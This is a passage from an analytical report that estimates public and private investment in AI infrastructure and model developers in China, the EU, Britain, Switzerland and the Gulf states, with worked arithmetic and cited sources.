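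State spending is harder to estimate. Beraja and colleagues found that guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Because most of the deals came after 2013, Recorded Future spread that total over the 11 years from 2013 to 2023, which gives about $17 billion a year. This is probably too high for AI, because Beraja and colleagues counted any firm whose registration mentioned terms such as "robotics", "automation" or "big data". But it also leaves out the funds China has launched since 2023. Recorded Future estimated the central government's research spending from the budgets of a few public bodies and had little confidence in the result. An older estimate that Beraja and colleagues cite put AI research spending at up to $10 billion in 2018.

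Goldman Sachs reports that officials plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in the computing network between 2026 and 2030. China's main planning agency has cited a projection of about 4 trillion yuan for the same years, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). The table divides both figures by five to give annual averages.

| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly amount |
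|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, from World Journal | Leading internet companies, 2026 | nearly $66 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, from Wallstreetcn | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, 2026 | $100 billion |
| Rhodium Group | AI infrastructure of technology and telecom companies, 2026 | $139 billion |
| China Finance 40 Forum, from The Korea Times | AI capital expenditure in China, 2026 | $160 billion |
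| Recorded Future | Guidance funds' investment in AI firms, 2013–2023 | $16.7 billion |
| Recorded Future | Central government AI research | several billion dollars |
| Goldman Sachs, from Wallstreetcn | National computing network, 2026–2030 | about $60 billion |
| Planning agency, from Radar Digital | National computing network, 2026–2030 | about $120 billion |

ByteDance accounts for much of the gap between the company estimates. It isn't publicly listed, so most information about its spending comes from anonymous sources. In May 2026, they said it was discussing spending 400 billion to 500 billion yuan that year, up to about $70 billion, compared with about $25 billion in 2025 (The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*, a headline in Singapore dollars). It planned to pay for much of this out of its profits. Bloomberg's total for the internet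 companies is hardly large enough to include this plan.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Doubling that and adding ByteDance's plan gives:

- 208 billion × 2 = 416 billion yuan
- 416 billion + 400 billion to 500 billion = 816 billion to 916 billion yuan, or about $122 billion to $137 billion

On the state side, take $16.7 billion for guidance funds and $3 billion to $10 billion for research. If the chip fund spends its latest $47.5 billion over five years, that adds another $9.5 billion a year:

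- $16.7 billion + $3 billion to $10 billion + $9.5 billion ≈ $29 billion to $36 billion

By this count, state investment is roughly a quarter of what the four companies spend, though the estimate is imprecise because it mixes figures from different years.

If the state paid for all of the larger projection for the computing network, 4 trillion yuan over five years, public spending would be slightly above the four companies' total. But the projection averages 800 billion yuan a year, less than Rhodium Group expects companies to spend in 2026 alone, so it may well include the companies' own data centres. Goldman Sachs describes a large part of Chinese AI investment as government-led, which can include projects that officials plan and others pay for.

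State-owned businesses also make it harder to separate state from private investment. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom pay for data centres partly with customer revenue. Chinese AI companies also rely heavily on bank loans, and the state owns the largest banks. One of them, Bank of China, promised in January 2025 to provide at least 1 trillion yuan to the AI industry over five years. If the AI boom fails, these banks will bear some of the losses, so the Chinese state carries more of the risk in AI than its direct investment suggests.

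Dollar spending also understates how much China is building. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese data centres had about 60% of the capacity of American ones in mid-2025, partly because they cost much less to build.

### State stakes in the leading developers

State funds have invested in several leading model developers but do not appear to control any of them. The clearest case is DeepSeek, which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, originally funded from his hedge fund.

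DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round in June 2026, including about $3 billion from Liang. The National AI Industry Investment Fund invested about $150 million. It had at one point planned to lead the round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without votes and with a five-year ban on selling. The state fund was the only outside investor to invest directly, keep its votes and avoid the ban, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which cites Reuters. Its 0.28% stake is too small to block Liang, but its vote may give officials a formal way to object.

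State-owned companies put in much more during DeepSeek's next round that autumn, which reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan. Registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that China Mobile and an entity under the state-backed broker CITIC Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the money:

- 7.7% × 105.5 billion yuan ≈ 8.1 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion each

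China Telecom also took part. All three invested through a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which gives China Mobile an indirect share of about 1.3%. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each contributed more than any state-owned company. China Mobile may have invested for ordinary commercial reasons, since it sells cloud computing.

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the owners of five leading developers through Chinese company records in August, before DeepSeek's second round.

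| Developer | Share traced to government bodies | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | Founder, with 81.6% |
| Moonshot | 18.1% | Founder, with 51.8% |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% |
| StepFun | Not yet known, but Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026 | Not yet known |
| MiniMax | None reported | Founder, through shares with extra votes |

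Moonshot's 18.1% is the combined stake of 18 government bodies, all of which hold their shares indirectly. The largest holder, the national pension fund (7.4%), has more reason to seek good returns than to steer AI research. Except for MiniMax, the percentages cover only the companies' operations in mainland China, and foreign investors may hold shares in a parent company abroad.

Private and stock market investors have supplied most of the developers' money. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Rhodium Group figures in World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. The AI fund's $150 million, about 1 billion yuan, is less than 1% of the 2026 sum. The state has not covered the developers' remaining shortfall either. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that DeepSeek's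 founder had said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

### Whether private money follows the state

Beraja and colleagues identified 4,115 AI firms that had received both government and private venture money. In 71% of them, the government invested first. They think government investment reassures private investors, who cannot easily tell which firms will benefit from government policy.

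Their best evidence is that private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company itself than when state money had reached it through other funds. The difference was greatest for companies that had produced little software, about which investors had the least other information. If the companies had needed only the cash, how they received it should have mattered less.

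The 71% figure does not show cause by itself. Many guidance funds have instructions to back young companies, and private investors may come in later, when a company is bigger. Officials may also have chosen companies that would have found private money anyway. The figure also leaves out companies that private investors never backed. Of the 9,623 AI firms that government funds invested in, 5,508 (57%) had no recorded private venture money by 2023.

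The state-backed firms' software output grew by about 500% after the investment, faster than that of privately backed firms. But the average privately backed firm had produced about three times as much software as the average state-backed firm by the time it received investment, and fast growth is easier from a low base. Beraja and colleagues wrote that more evidence was needed to know whether the results justified the cost.

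Their data end in 2023 and cover fields from robots to facial recognition. The leading model developers have usually followed the reverse order. WireScreen found that none of the five began as a state-owned company and that state money came later.

### Why the state invests

Chinese start-ups lost much of their private funding after 2018. Foreign investors' share of venture deals by value fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened and Washington prepared to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Beijing made the shortage worse by tightening the rules on investment products that had supplied much of the domestic money and by cracking down on internet companies in 2021, when it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. State-owned capital partly filled the gap, and by 2024 it made up 82% of new contributions to venture funds, Wang reports.

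AI suffered less than other industries. Its share of Chinese venture deals by value rose from 11.7% to 20.5% by 2024, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026). By 2026 the best-known developers could raise large sums without much state help, which may be why the AI fund took a smaller part in DeepSeek's first round than it had planned.

American trade restrictions probably sped up China's existing policy of funding its own chip industry, since the government's chip fund dates from 2014. The United States cut the telecom company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and extended its controls in 2020 to some foreign-made products that use American technology. Liu argues in *China's Economic Grand Strategy* that these measures showed Beijing that a commercially successful company could still be vulnerable. The government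 set up the AI fund within days of another tightening in January 2025.

Tencent's capital expenditure fell during 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. More money would not have helped Tencent unless someone could supply the chips, and building a domestic chip industry takes longer than most private investors will wait. Rhodium Group expects any larger state effort to stay focused on chips, not on model developers.

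The companies may still need more state help. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 but negative 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Alibaba then raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. If share prices fell sharply, Chinese companies would find it harder to raise money this way, and Beijing would have to decide whether to let them cut back on AI spending.

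### Idle data centres

Many of the data centres from the 2023 boom have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, according to Wang, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. In November 2026 the Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's training school, criticised local governments for buying land and chips without finding out what customers needed. Some of the centres had chips too weak for large language models, so China had too much low-grade computing and too little advanced computing. The newspaper put the national occupancy rate for computing racks at 71.4% at the end of June. That figure does not contradict Wang's, because an occupied rack can hold chips that nobody is using.

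Guidance funds waste money partly because of local officials' incentives. When Beijing names a priority, officials want a project they can finish before their next promotion, and a data centre is easier to show off than research. Beijing has told them to avoid duplicating one another's projects and has tightened approvals for new centres, but many observers doubt it will enforce this strictly.

Wang defends the system by arguing that overcapacity hurts investors but spreads the technology. China had about 500 electric vehicle ventures in the late 2010s, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors had such low costs that BYD overtook Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. AI has followed a similar path so far. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, and their price war cut the cost of using models by more than 90%.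 Chinese companies are now finding customers abroad.

This is a better defence of the crowded AI model market than of the empty data centres. Private companies did much of the price cutting, and DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026. A car factory can also switch to making a better car, whereas a data centre with unsuitable chips has to replace its most expensive equipment. In many cases, companies owned by local governments will bear the loss.

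## Europe and Britain: public money to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers

The European Union and Britain both want to rely less on American suppliers, but those suppliers spend far more than either of them. The EU wants private companies to build its next AI data centres and will pay only by buying some of the computing once they open, whereas many Chinese local governments built data centres before they knew who would use them. Britain is investing in AI companies through a state fund and putting about twice as much into its chip industry.

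### What a foreign government could cut off

The EU depends on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reported that a note for the EU leaders who met in Dublin in November 2026 listed computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models among the things Europe gets from overseas.

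The main argument for public spending is that a foreign supplier, or its government, could withdraw any of these. The US export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how this might happen. It lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use other developers' models in the meantime. An order covering every American developer for a year would do much more damage.

How quickly a cut-off would hurt depends on what the supplier provides. A developer can switch off access to a model on its own servers almost at once. Chips already installed in a European data centre would keep working after an export ban, but the owner could not buy more or replace worn-out ones. Users could also keep running any open model they had already downloaded.

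European data centres would therefore have done little for Anthropic's customers in June, who had lost access to a model rather than computing power. To protect itself against a similar order, Europe needs good models it can run itself, as well as data centres to run them in.

### Seven gigafactories

The EU uses the term "AI gigafactory" for a data centre large enough to develop very large AI models and run them for many users. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* created the legal basis for gigafactories in January 2026. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful of the EU's 19 existing "AI factories", smaller centres linked to public supercomputers.

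EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, opened the bidding in July. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for four medium-sized and three large gigafactories, each built in two phases. EuroHPC JU measures size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip but expects bidders to install the latest processors, so a site could reach 100,000 H100 equivalents with far fewer chips. The largest existing AI factory, built around the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 chips.

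| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Matching money from national governments | at least as much | at least as much |

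For all seven sites, the EU's share would be:

- First phase: 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion
- Second phase: up to 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

If national governments match the EU's planned contribution, public money will total €10 billion. The Commission expects private investors to supply another €20 billion. But the second phase depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, so the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion of its own money.

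The full €30 billion, about $35 billion, would reach the gigafactories over several years. Microsoft alone expects to spend nearly five times as much, $170 billion, in 2026. The €1 billion that the EU has firmly committed equals about two and a half days of Microsoft's spending. The whole programme comes to less than 0.2% of the EU's annual GDP of roughly €19 trillion.

### Paying after the doors open

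The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. National governments must at least match that contribution, and the private consortium pays the rest, including running costs. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, thinks this arrangement looks more like a public subsidy for private companies than a traditional EU-funded resource.

The regulation allowed the EU to pay part of the construction cost and own a corresponding share of the equipment for at least five years. In an earlier set of answers, EuroHPC JU told bidders they could choose between this arrangement and an advance purchase of computing time, but the final tender offers only the advance purchase.

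Suppose the computing equipment for the first phase of a large site costs €1.2 billion. The EU could pay at most 17% of that, or €204 million, slightly more than the €200 million it plans to pay. If national governments added €200 million, public buyers would pay €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year, starting when the site opened. The consortium would have to raise the full €1.2 billion, plus the cost of the building, before then.

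This arrangement is somewhere between procurement and state investment. If the consortium never finishes the site, taxpayers should lose little, since they pay only for computing that is ready to use. If the site opens but attracts few customers, public buyers still pay for the computing time they promised to buy, and the consortium takes the loss on the rest. NASA helped its cargo companies more by paying them at milestones during development. The European promise to buy computing time may make it easier to borrow, but bidders still need lenders or shareholders who will wait for their money.

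Public buyers could also end up overpaying. In the second phase, the price for each unit of computing performance must be no higher than in the first. Berg and Ho assumed that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. On that assumption, the same computing would cost much less after two years:

- 1 ÷ 1.3² ≈ 59% of the original price

A ceiling at the original price would then give buyers little protection, although it would be worth more if chip shortages kept prices high.

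### Who can use the computing

Public bodies can use the EU's share for free, as can small and growing companies for their own innovation and industrial users working on certain EU-funded research. The EU may also hold competitions to give free access to projects that develop open frontier models. These projects would probably do the most to address what happened in June, because their models would be available across Europe.

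The consortium sells the rest of the computing to customers anywhere in the world. Amazon, Microsoft or Google could become an "anchor customer" by committing early to buy a large amount of capacity. The gigafactory itself must stay under European control, and its operating data must stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign laws. These conditions need not apply to the services an anchor customer sells from its part of the site, but the operator must still screen the final users. A public board must approve major changes of ownership and any foreign customer that raises security concerns.

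Open Future, a European group that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that European demand may be too small at first to pay for the sites. They may therefore need as customers the same American companies that the programme is supposed to make Europe less dependent on. The tender asks bidders to show how they would find more European customers over time. Even so, a site that leased most of its capacity to a hyperscaler would do little more for European independence than an ordinary commercial data centre.

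### Bids and delays

Eighteen EU countries have joined the purchase. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing large sites, while Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are competing for the smaller ones, according to Observator News' *UE a lansat un program de 30 mld. € pentru 7 gigafabrici*, a Romanian report citing Politico.

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027, because some governments had not finished approving their share of the money. The deadline for large sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission still hopes to choose the winners in early 2027. They would then have up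 to 18 months to open their sites, so the first may not operate until the second half of 2028.

TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes several of the likely bidders. Telefónica leads a Spanish group that includes the national government and the bank Santander. Orange and Iliad belong to a French-led consortium called AION. The Swedish telecom company Telia has joined Nokia and three smaller companies to propose linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecom company, was considering a bid but was wary of the economics. Its hesitation suggests that a guaranteed customer for part of the capacity may not be enough to persuade every investor.

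### The €500 billion estimate

At the Dublin summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment in computing, semiconductors and advanced AI models to achieve technological sovereignty. She did not say over how many years. The money would come from private investors and the next EU budget, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

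If Europe spread the investment over seven years, the usual length of an EU budget, it would come to:

- €500 billion ÷ 7 ≈ €71 billion a year, or about 0.4% of the EU's GDP

The Manhattan Project took the same share of American GDP at its peak, but the government paid for all of it. Even the full €71 billion, about $83 billion, would be half of what Microsoft is spending in 2026.

Von der Leyen blamed a lack of funding, saying that Europe creates more technology start-ups than the United States but that many cannot raise enough to expand. She wants to make it easier to invest savings across the EU, which would bring in private money without making the state an owner. The Commission has promised a financing proposal, and EU leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

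### Britain's fund and budget

Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is closer to state investment than the EU's advance purchases, because it buys shares in British AI companies. In June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a sovereign compute strategy to support domestic start-ups, and the government put £1.1 billion into the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The chip money is about $1.5 billion, or 3% of what Congress approved for American chipmaking in 2022.

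The autumn budget added an AI package of more than £600 million, but most of it has little to do with foreign suppliers. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists six items totalling £535 million.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | New programme |
| AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | £120 million | Existing body |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million | New programme |
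| National Cyber Shield, a defensive network of AI agents | £60 million | First announced in May |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Addition to the existing fund |
| Sovereign AI research and development procurement | £60 million | Purchases from AI companies |

Only the last two, worth £120 million, are meant mainly to build up British suppliers. The headline total may also include money that departments had already planned to spend.

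That £120 million, the £500 million fund and the £1.1 billion for chips total about £1.7 billion ($2.3 billion), or about 0.06% of British GDP. The four hyperscalers spend as much in a little over a day. Some of these sums may overlap, which would make the true total smaller.

Government purchases from British companies could matter more than these sums suggest. Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, complained that public cloud contracts had gone to American hyperscalers by default for years. His company would benefit from a change, but ordinary government purchases do create demand that the fund cannot. An order from a health service also gives a start-up evidence of demand to show private investors, much as early orders from the military and NASA helped chipmakers in the 1960s.

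### Apertus: a public model on a small budget

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has already built a model with public money. The country's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and its national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from more than 1,000 languages, and published the model and its training methods.

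Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, so the larger version needed about:

- 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out two years earlier. The developers used the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, whose Nvidia chips can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory. If they reached 40% of that, the training took:

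- 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 4.4 million chip-hours

At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, this would cost $9 million to $13 million. The estimate leaves out staff, data preparation, earlier experiments and the smaller version. It also depends on Switzerland already having a suitable supercomputer, which it had bought for general scientific use.

On multilingual tests, Apertus could compete with open models of a similar size but was well behind the best commercial models of its time. It is most useful where openness matters more than peak performance. A hospital or government office can run it on its own computers, researchers can inspect how it was made, and no foreign supplier can withdraw it. For difficult programming or research, most users would still want a frontier model.

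### Too small for the frontier

A large gigafactory could train a much bigger model than Apertus. If the consortium gave all 100,000 chips to a single project for 100 days, they could perform:

- 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 16 times GPT-4's training, but it would come at least five years later. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from 2023 to 2028, the rate in Berg and Ho's analysis, the largest would reach:

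- 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 4⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations

That is about 60 times what the gigafactory could do. The trend may slow, and better methods can make up for some missing compute. But the public also owns only a share of the computing time, and the consortium is only required to do its best to provide that share in one block for a large training run. A gigafactory is more likely to produce good specialised or open models than to match the leading American developers.

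The seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents after expansion. By Berg and Ho's method, the hyperscalers' 2026 spending could buy up to 14 million, so the programme would equal about 4% of that. It would still more than double the EU's AI computing capacity, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the chips will probably still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware. The tender encourages but does not require bidders to add European chips in the second phase. It expects European-controlled software to be running within four years of a site's opening. The sites would therefore protect users from suddenly losing a cloud service, but the US government could still stop the sites from replacing their chips.

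### Computing or adoption

Some critics doubt that Europe will use all this computing. *Built for Purpose?*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, recommended that bidders quantify expected workloads and show commitments from users. The tender does ask for evidence such as letters of intent from customers. The Commission argues that demand for computing is already very high. It could be right, since European companies rent much of what they need from hyperscalers, but it is less clear whether they would switch to a new supplier that may cost more or offer fewer services.

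Public money might do more good by helping companies and public services use AI. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland. If other countries caught up with Finland, many more companies could benefit than from a few large data centres. She listed adoption first among her priorities, ahead of computing.

Faster adoption can increase dependence, however, because many companies would choose American models. How to divide the money therefore depends on how likely a cut-off is and how long it would last. If most interruptions resemble the one in June, it would be cheaper to use several suppliers and keep a tested open model in reserve. A government that fears a long break with Washington has a better reason to pay for European computing, and eventually for European chips.

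### Money from defence budgets

Defence budgets could provide far more than the EU's research programmes. In 2025 the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. Of this, 1.5% can go to related needs such as infrastructure, cybersecurity and industry. If the whole EU spent that share, a tenth of it would come to:

- €19 trillion × 1.5% × 10% ≈ €28 billion a year

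This would nearly pay for the whole gigafactory programme every year. But some EU countries are outside NATO, and governments can use projects they had already planned, such as roads and bridges, to help meet the 1.5%. AI would also have to compete for money with ammunition and air defence, just as the Pentagon's software budget had to compete with the Iran war.

The gigafactories would need changes before armies could rely on them. The tender allows sensitive defence research but does not require sites to handle classified information. Military users would probably want separate, better-protected facilities, and governments might have to own them outright.

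## The Gulf states: state funds as owners of AI companies and data centres

While Europe tries to rely less on American AI suppliers, Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have bought shares in them, mostly through sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). These funds invest in the same funding rounds as venture capital firms, so some of what looks like private AI investment is state money. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose capital is Abu Dhabi, are also building data centres at home, partly for American customers.

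### MGX and its outside investors

The most active Gulf investor is MGX, which Abu Dhabi launched in 2024. Its founding partners were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs MGX and controls G42.

Not all of MGX's money comes from the state. In July 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). Only part of what MGX invests should therefore be counted as state money. Chinese guidance funds often hand state money to private managers, whereas MGX, which is chaired by a senior official, also invests other people's money.

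MGX plans to spend about $10 billion a year, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. That is about 1.8% of the UAE's GDP of roughly $550 billion, close to the 2.2% of American GDP that the four hyperscalers spend. But AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, so MGX can buy only a small part of the industry with its planned spending.

### Stakes in the leading developers

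The funds usually announce that they have joined a funding round but not how much they invested. The table combines press reports, company announcements and summaries of MGX's board meetings from the state news agency, WAM, such as *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026).

| Developer | Gulf investor | Known investments | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | 2025 round at a $300 billion valuation; employees' shares, by February 2026; $122 billion round, March 2026; first part of a new round, November 2026 | Not public |
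| Anthropic | MGX | $30 billion round, February 2026; $65 billion round, May 2026; stock market listing, November 2026 | Paper gain of about $20 billion |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | $13 billion round, September 2025 | Not public |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Humain, a Saudi state company | $20 billion round, January 2026 | $3 billion |
| xAI | MGX | December 2024 round; the same $20 billion round | Not public |
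| xAI | Qatar Investment Authority | December 2024 round; the same $20 billion round | Not public |

The $20 billion gain comes from an MGX spokesperson, who calculated it from Anthropic's closing price of $97.17 on its first day of trading, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). It gives a rough idea of how much of Anthropic MGX owns. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported that a price of $78 a share would value the company at about $1.4 trillion, so:

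- Value of Anthropic at the first close: $1.4 trillion × 97.17 ÷ 78 ≈ $1.74 trillion
- MGX's gain as a share of that: $20 billion ÷ $1.74 trillion ≈ 1.1%

MGX must own more than 1.1% of Anthropic, because its shares are worth the gain plus what it paid for them. It probably owns less than 5%, since Anthropic's prospectus named Amazon and Alphabet as its only large shareholders.

The gain is much larger than the sum MGX invested. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, put just over $4.5 billion into Anthropic for a stake of about 1%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). MGX already held shares before the February round and may have paid less for them.

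### How much of a round is state money

OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026 shows how to estimate the state's share when the investor keeps its contribution private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* gives the largest contributions: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and more than $3 billion from individuals. This leaves:

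- $122 billion − $50 billion − $30 billion − $30 billion − $3 billion = $9 billion

MGX shared this remainder with several other investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and T. Rowe Price. If MGX had supplied all of it, its share of the round would have been about 7%. If it supplied a third, or $3 billion, its share would have been 2.5%. If half of that $3 billion came from private investors, the state's share would have been only about 1.2%.

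State money played a larger part in xAI's round. Humain, then owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion, or 15% of the $20 billion total. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority also invested.

xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI raised $237 billion in four rounds between January and May 2026. If MGX had spent its whole $10 billion for the year on them, it and Humain would have supplied 5.5% of the total. Qatar's contributions would raise this figure and MGX's outside money would lower it, so the true share was probably well under a tenth.

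The state funds' share could rise quickly if other investors held back. In October 2026 UAE funds discussed putting up to $10 billion into a new $30 billion OpenAI round, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). OpenAI then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more cautious, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). MGX contributed to the first $11 billion, but the size of its contribution is not public. If the UAE funds had still invested $10 billion, they would have provided at least half of the smaller round.

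Some Gulf purchases gave AI companies no new money. When MGX bought shares from OpenAI's employees, the employees received the cash. MGX also joined BlackRock and other investors in buying Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, which went to the previous owners. The buyers have since committed another $5 billion to expand the business, and only that money pays for new compute.

### Stargate UAE: what is standing

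In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the UAE announced a data centre campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia chips that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate. This phase will cost about $30 billion, or about 5% of the UAE's GDP, although its partners will probably split the cost over several years.

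An executive at the data centre company Khazna said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that within about a year of the announcement, builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and begun to install equipment. The first American chips had arrived by May 2026. In late October the two buildings were still due to open by the end of the year. Their 200 megawatts would make up a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the whole campus. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

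The rest may not be built as a single campus. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials are now considering a network of smaller sites across the country, some underground and with air defences, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Spreading out the chips would make each site a smaller target, but every site would need its own grid connection and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

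### Humain: what is running

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The company plans three gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and more than six by 2034. By September 2026 its cloud was serving government and business customers on Nvidia chips, and a second system with AMD chips was open, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

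These systems are much smaller than the targets. In October Humain expanded its Nvidia order to about 27,000 chips, which would use 84 megawatts. That is about 5% of the 1.7 gigawatts the company wants in 2027. Most of those chips are due from mid-2027 and still depend on final agreements. Construction has started on the first 100 megawatts of a site at Neom, on the Red Sea, but the first customers will not move in before late 2027.

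The Saudi state pays for Humain in several ways. In November 2026 the state oil company, Aramco, took 49% of Humain and agreed to contribute 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during the year, while the Public Investment Fund kept 51%. The National Infrastructure Fund, another state body, will lend up to $667 million for chips and grid connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain also wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion through a domestic data centre fund. If its data centres cost as much per gigawatt as Stargate UAE:

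- Cost of three gigawatts: 3 × $30 billion = $90 billion
- Money identified so far: $2.6 billion + $0.7 billion + $2.5 billion = $5.8 billion, or about 6%

Humain wants to sign up customers first and use their contracts to attract lenders and investors, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). It does not expect the state to cover the rest of the cost. Humain's stake in xAI fits this plan, because the two companies had already agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centres in Saudi Arabia. If too few customers sign up, the Saudi state will bear most of the loss on whatever Humain has built.

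### Falcon and other state-funded models

Abu Dhabi has also paid for models of its own. Its government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which released Falcon 180B, one of the strongest open models of its time, in September 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the same rule as for Switzerland's Apertus, training took about:

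- 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

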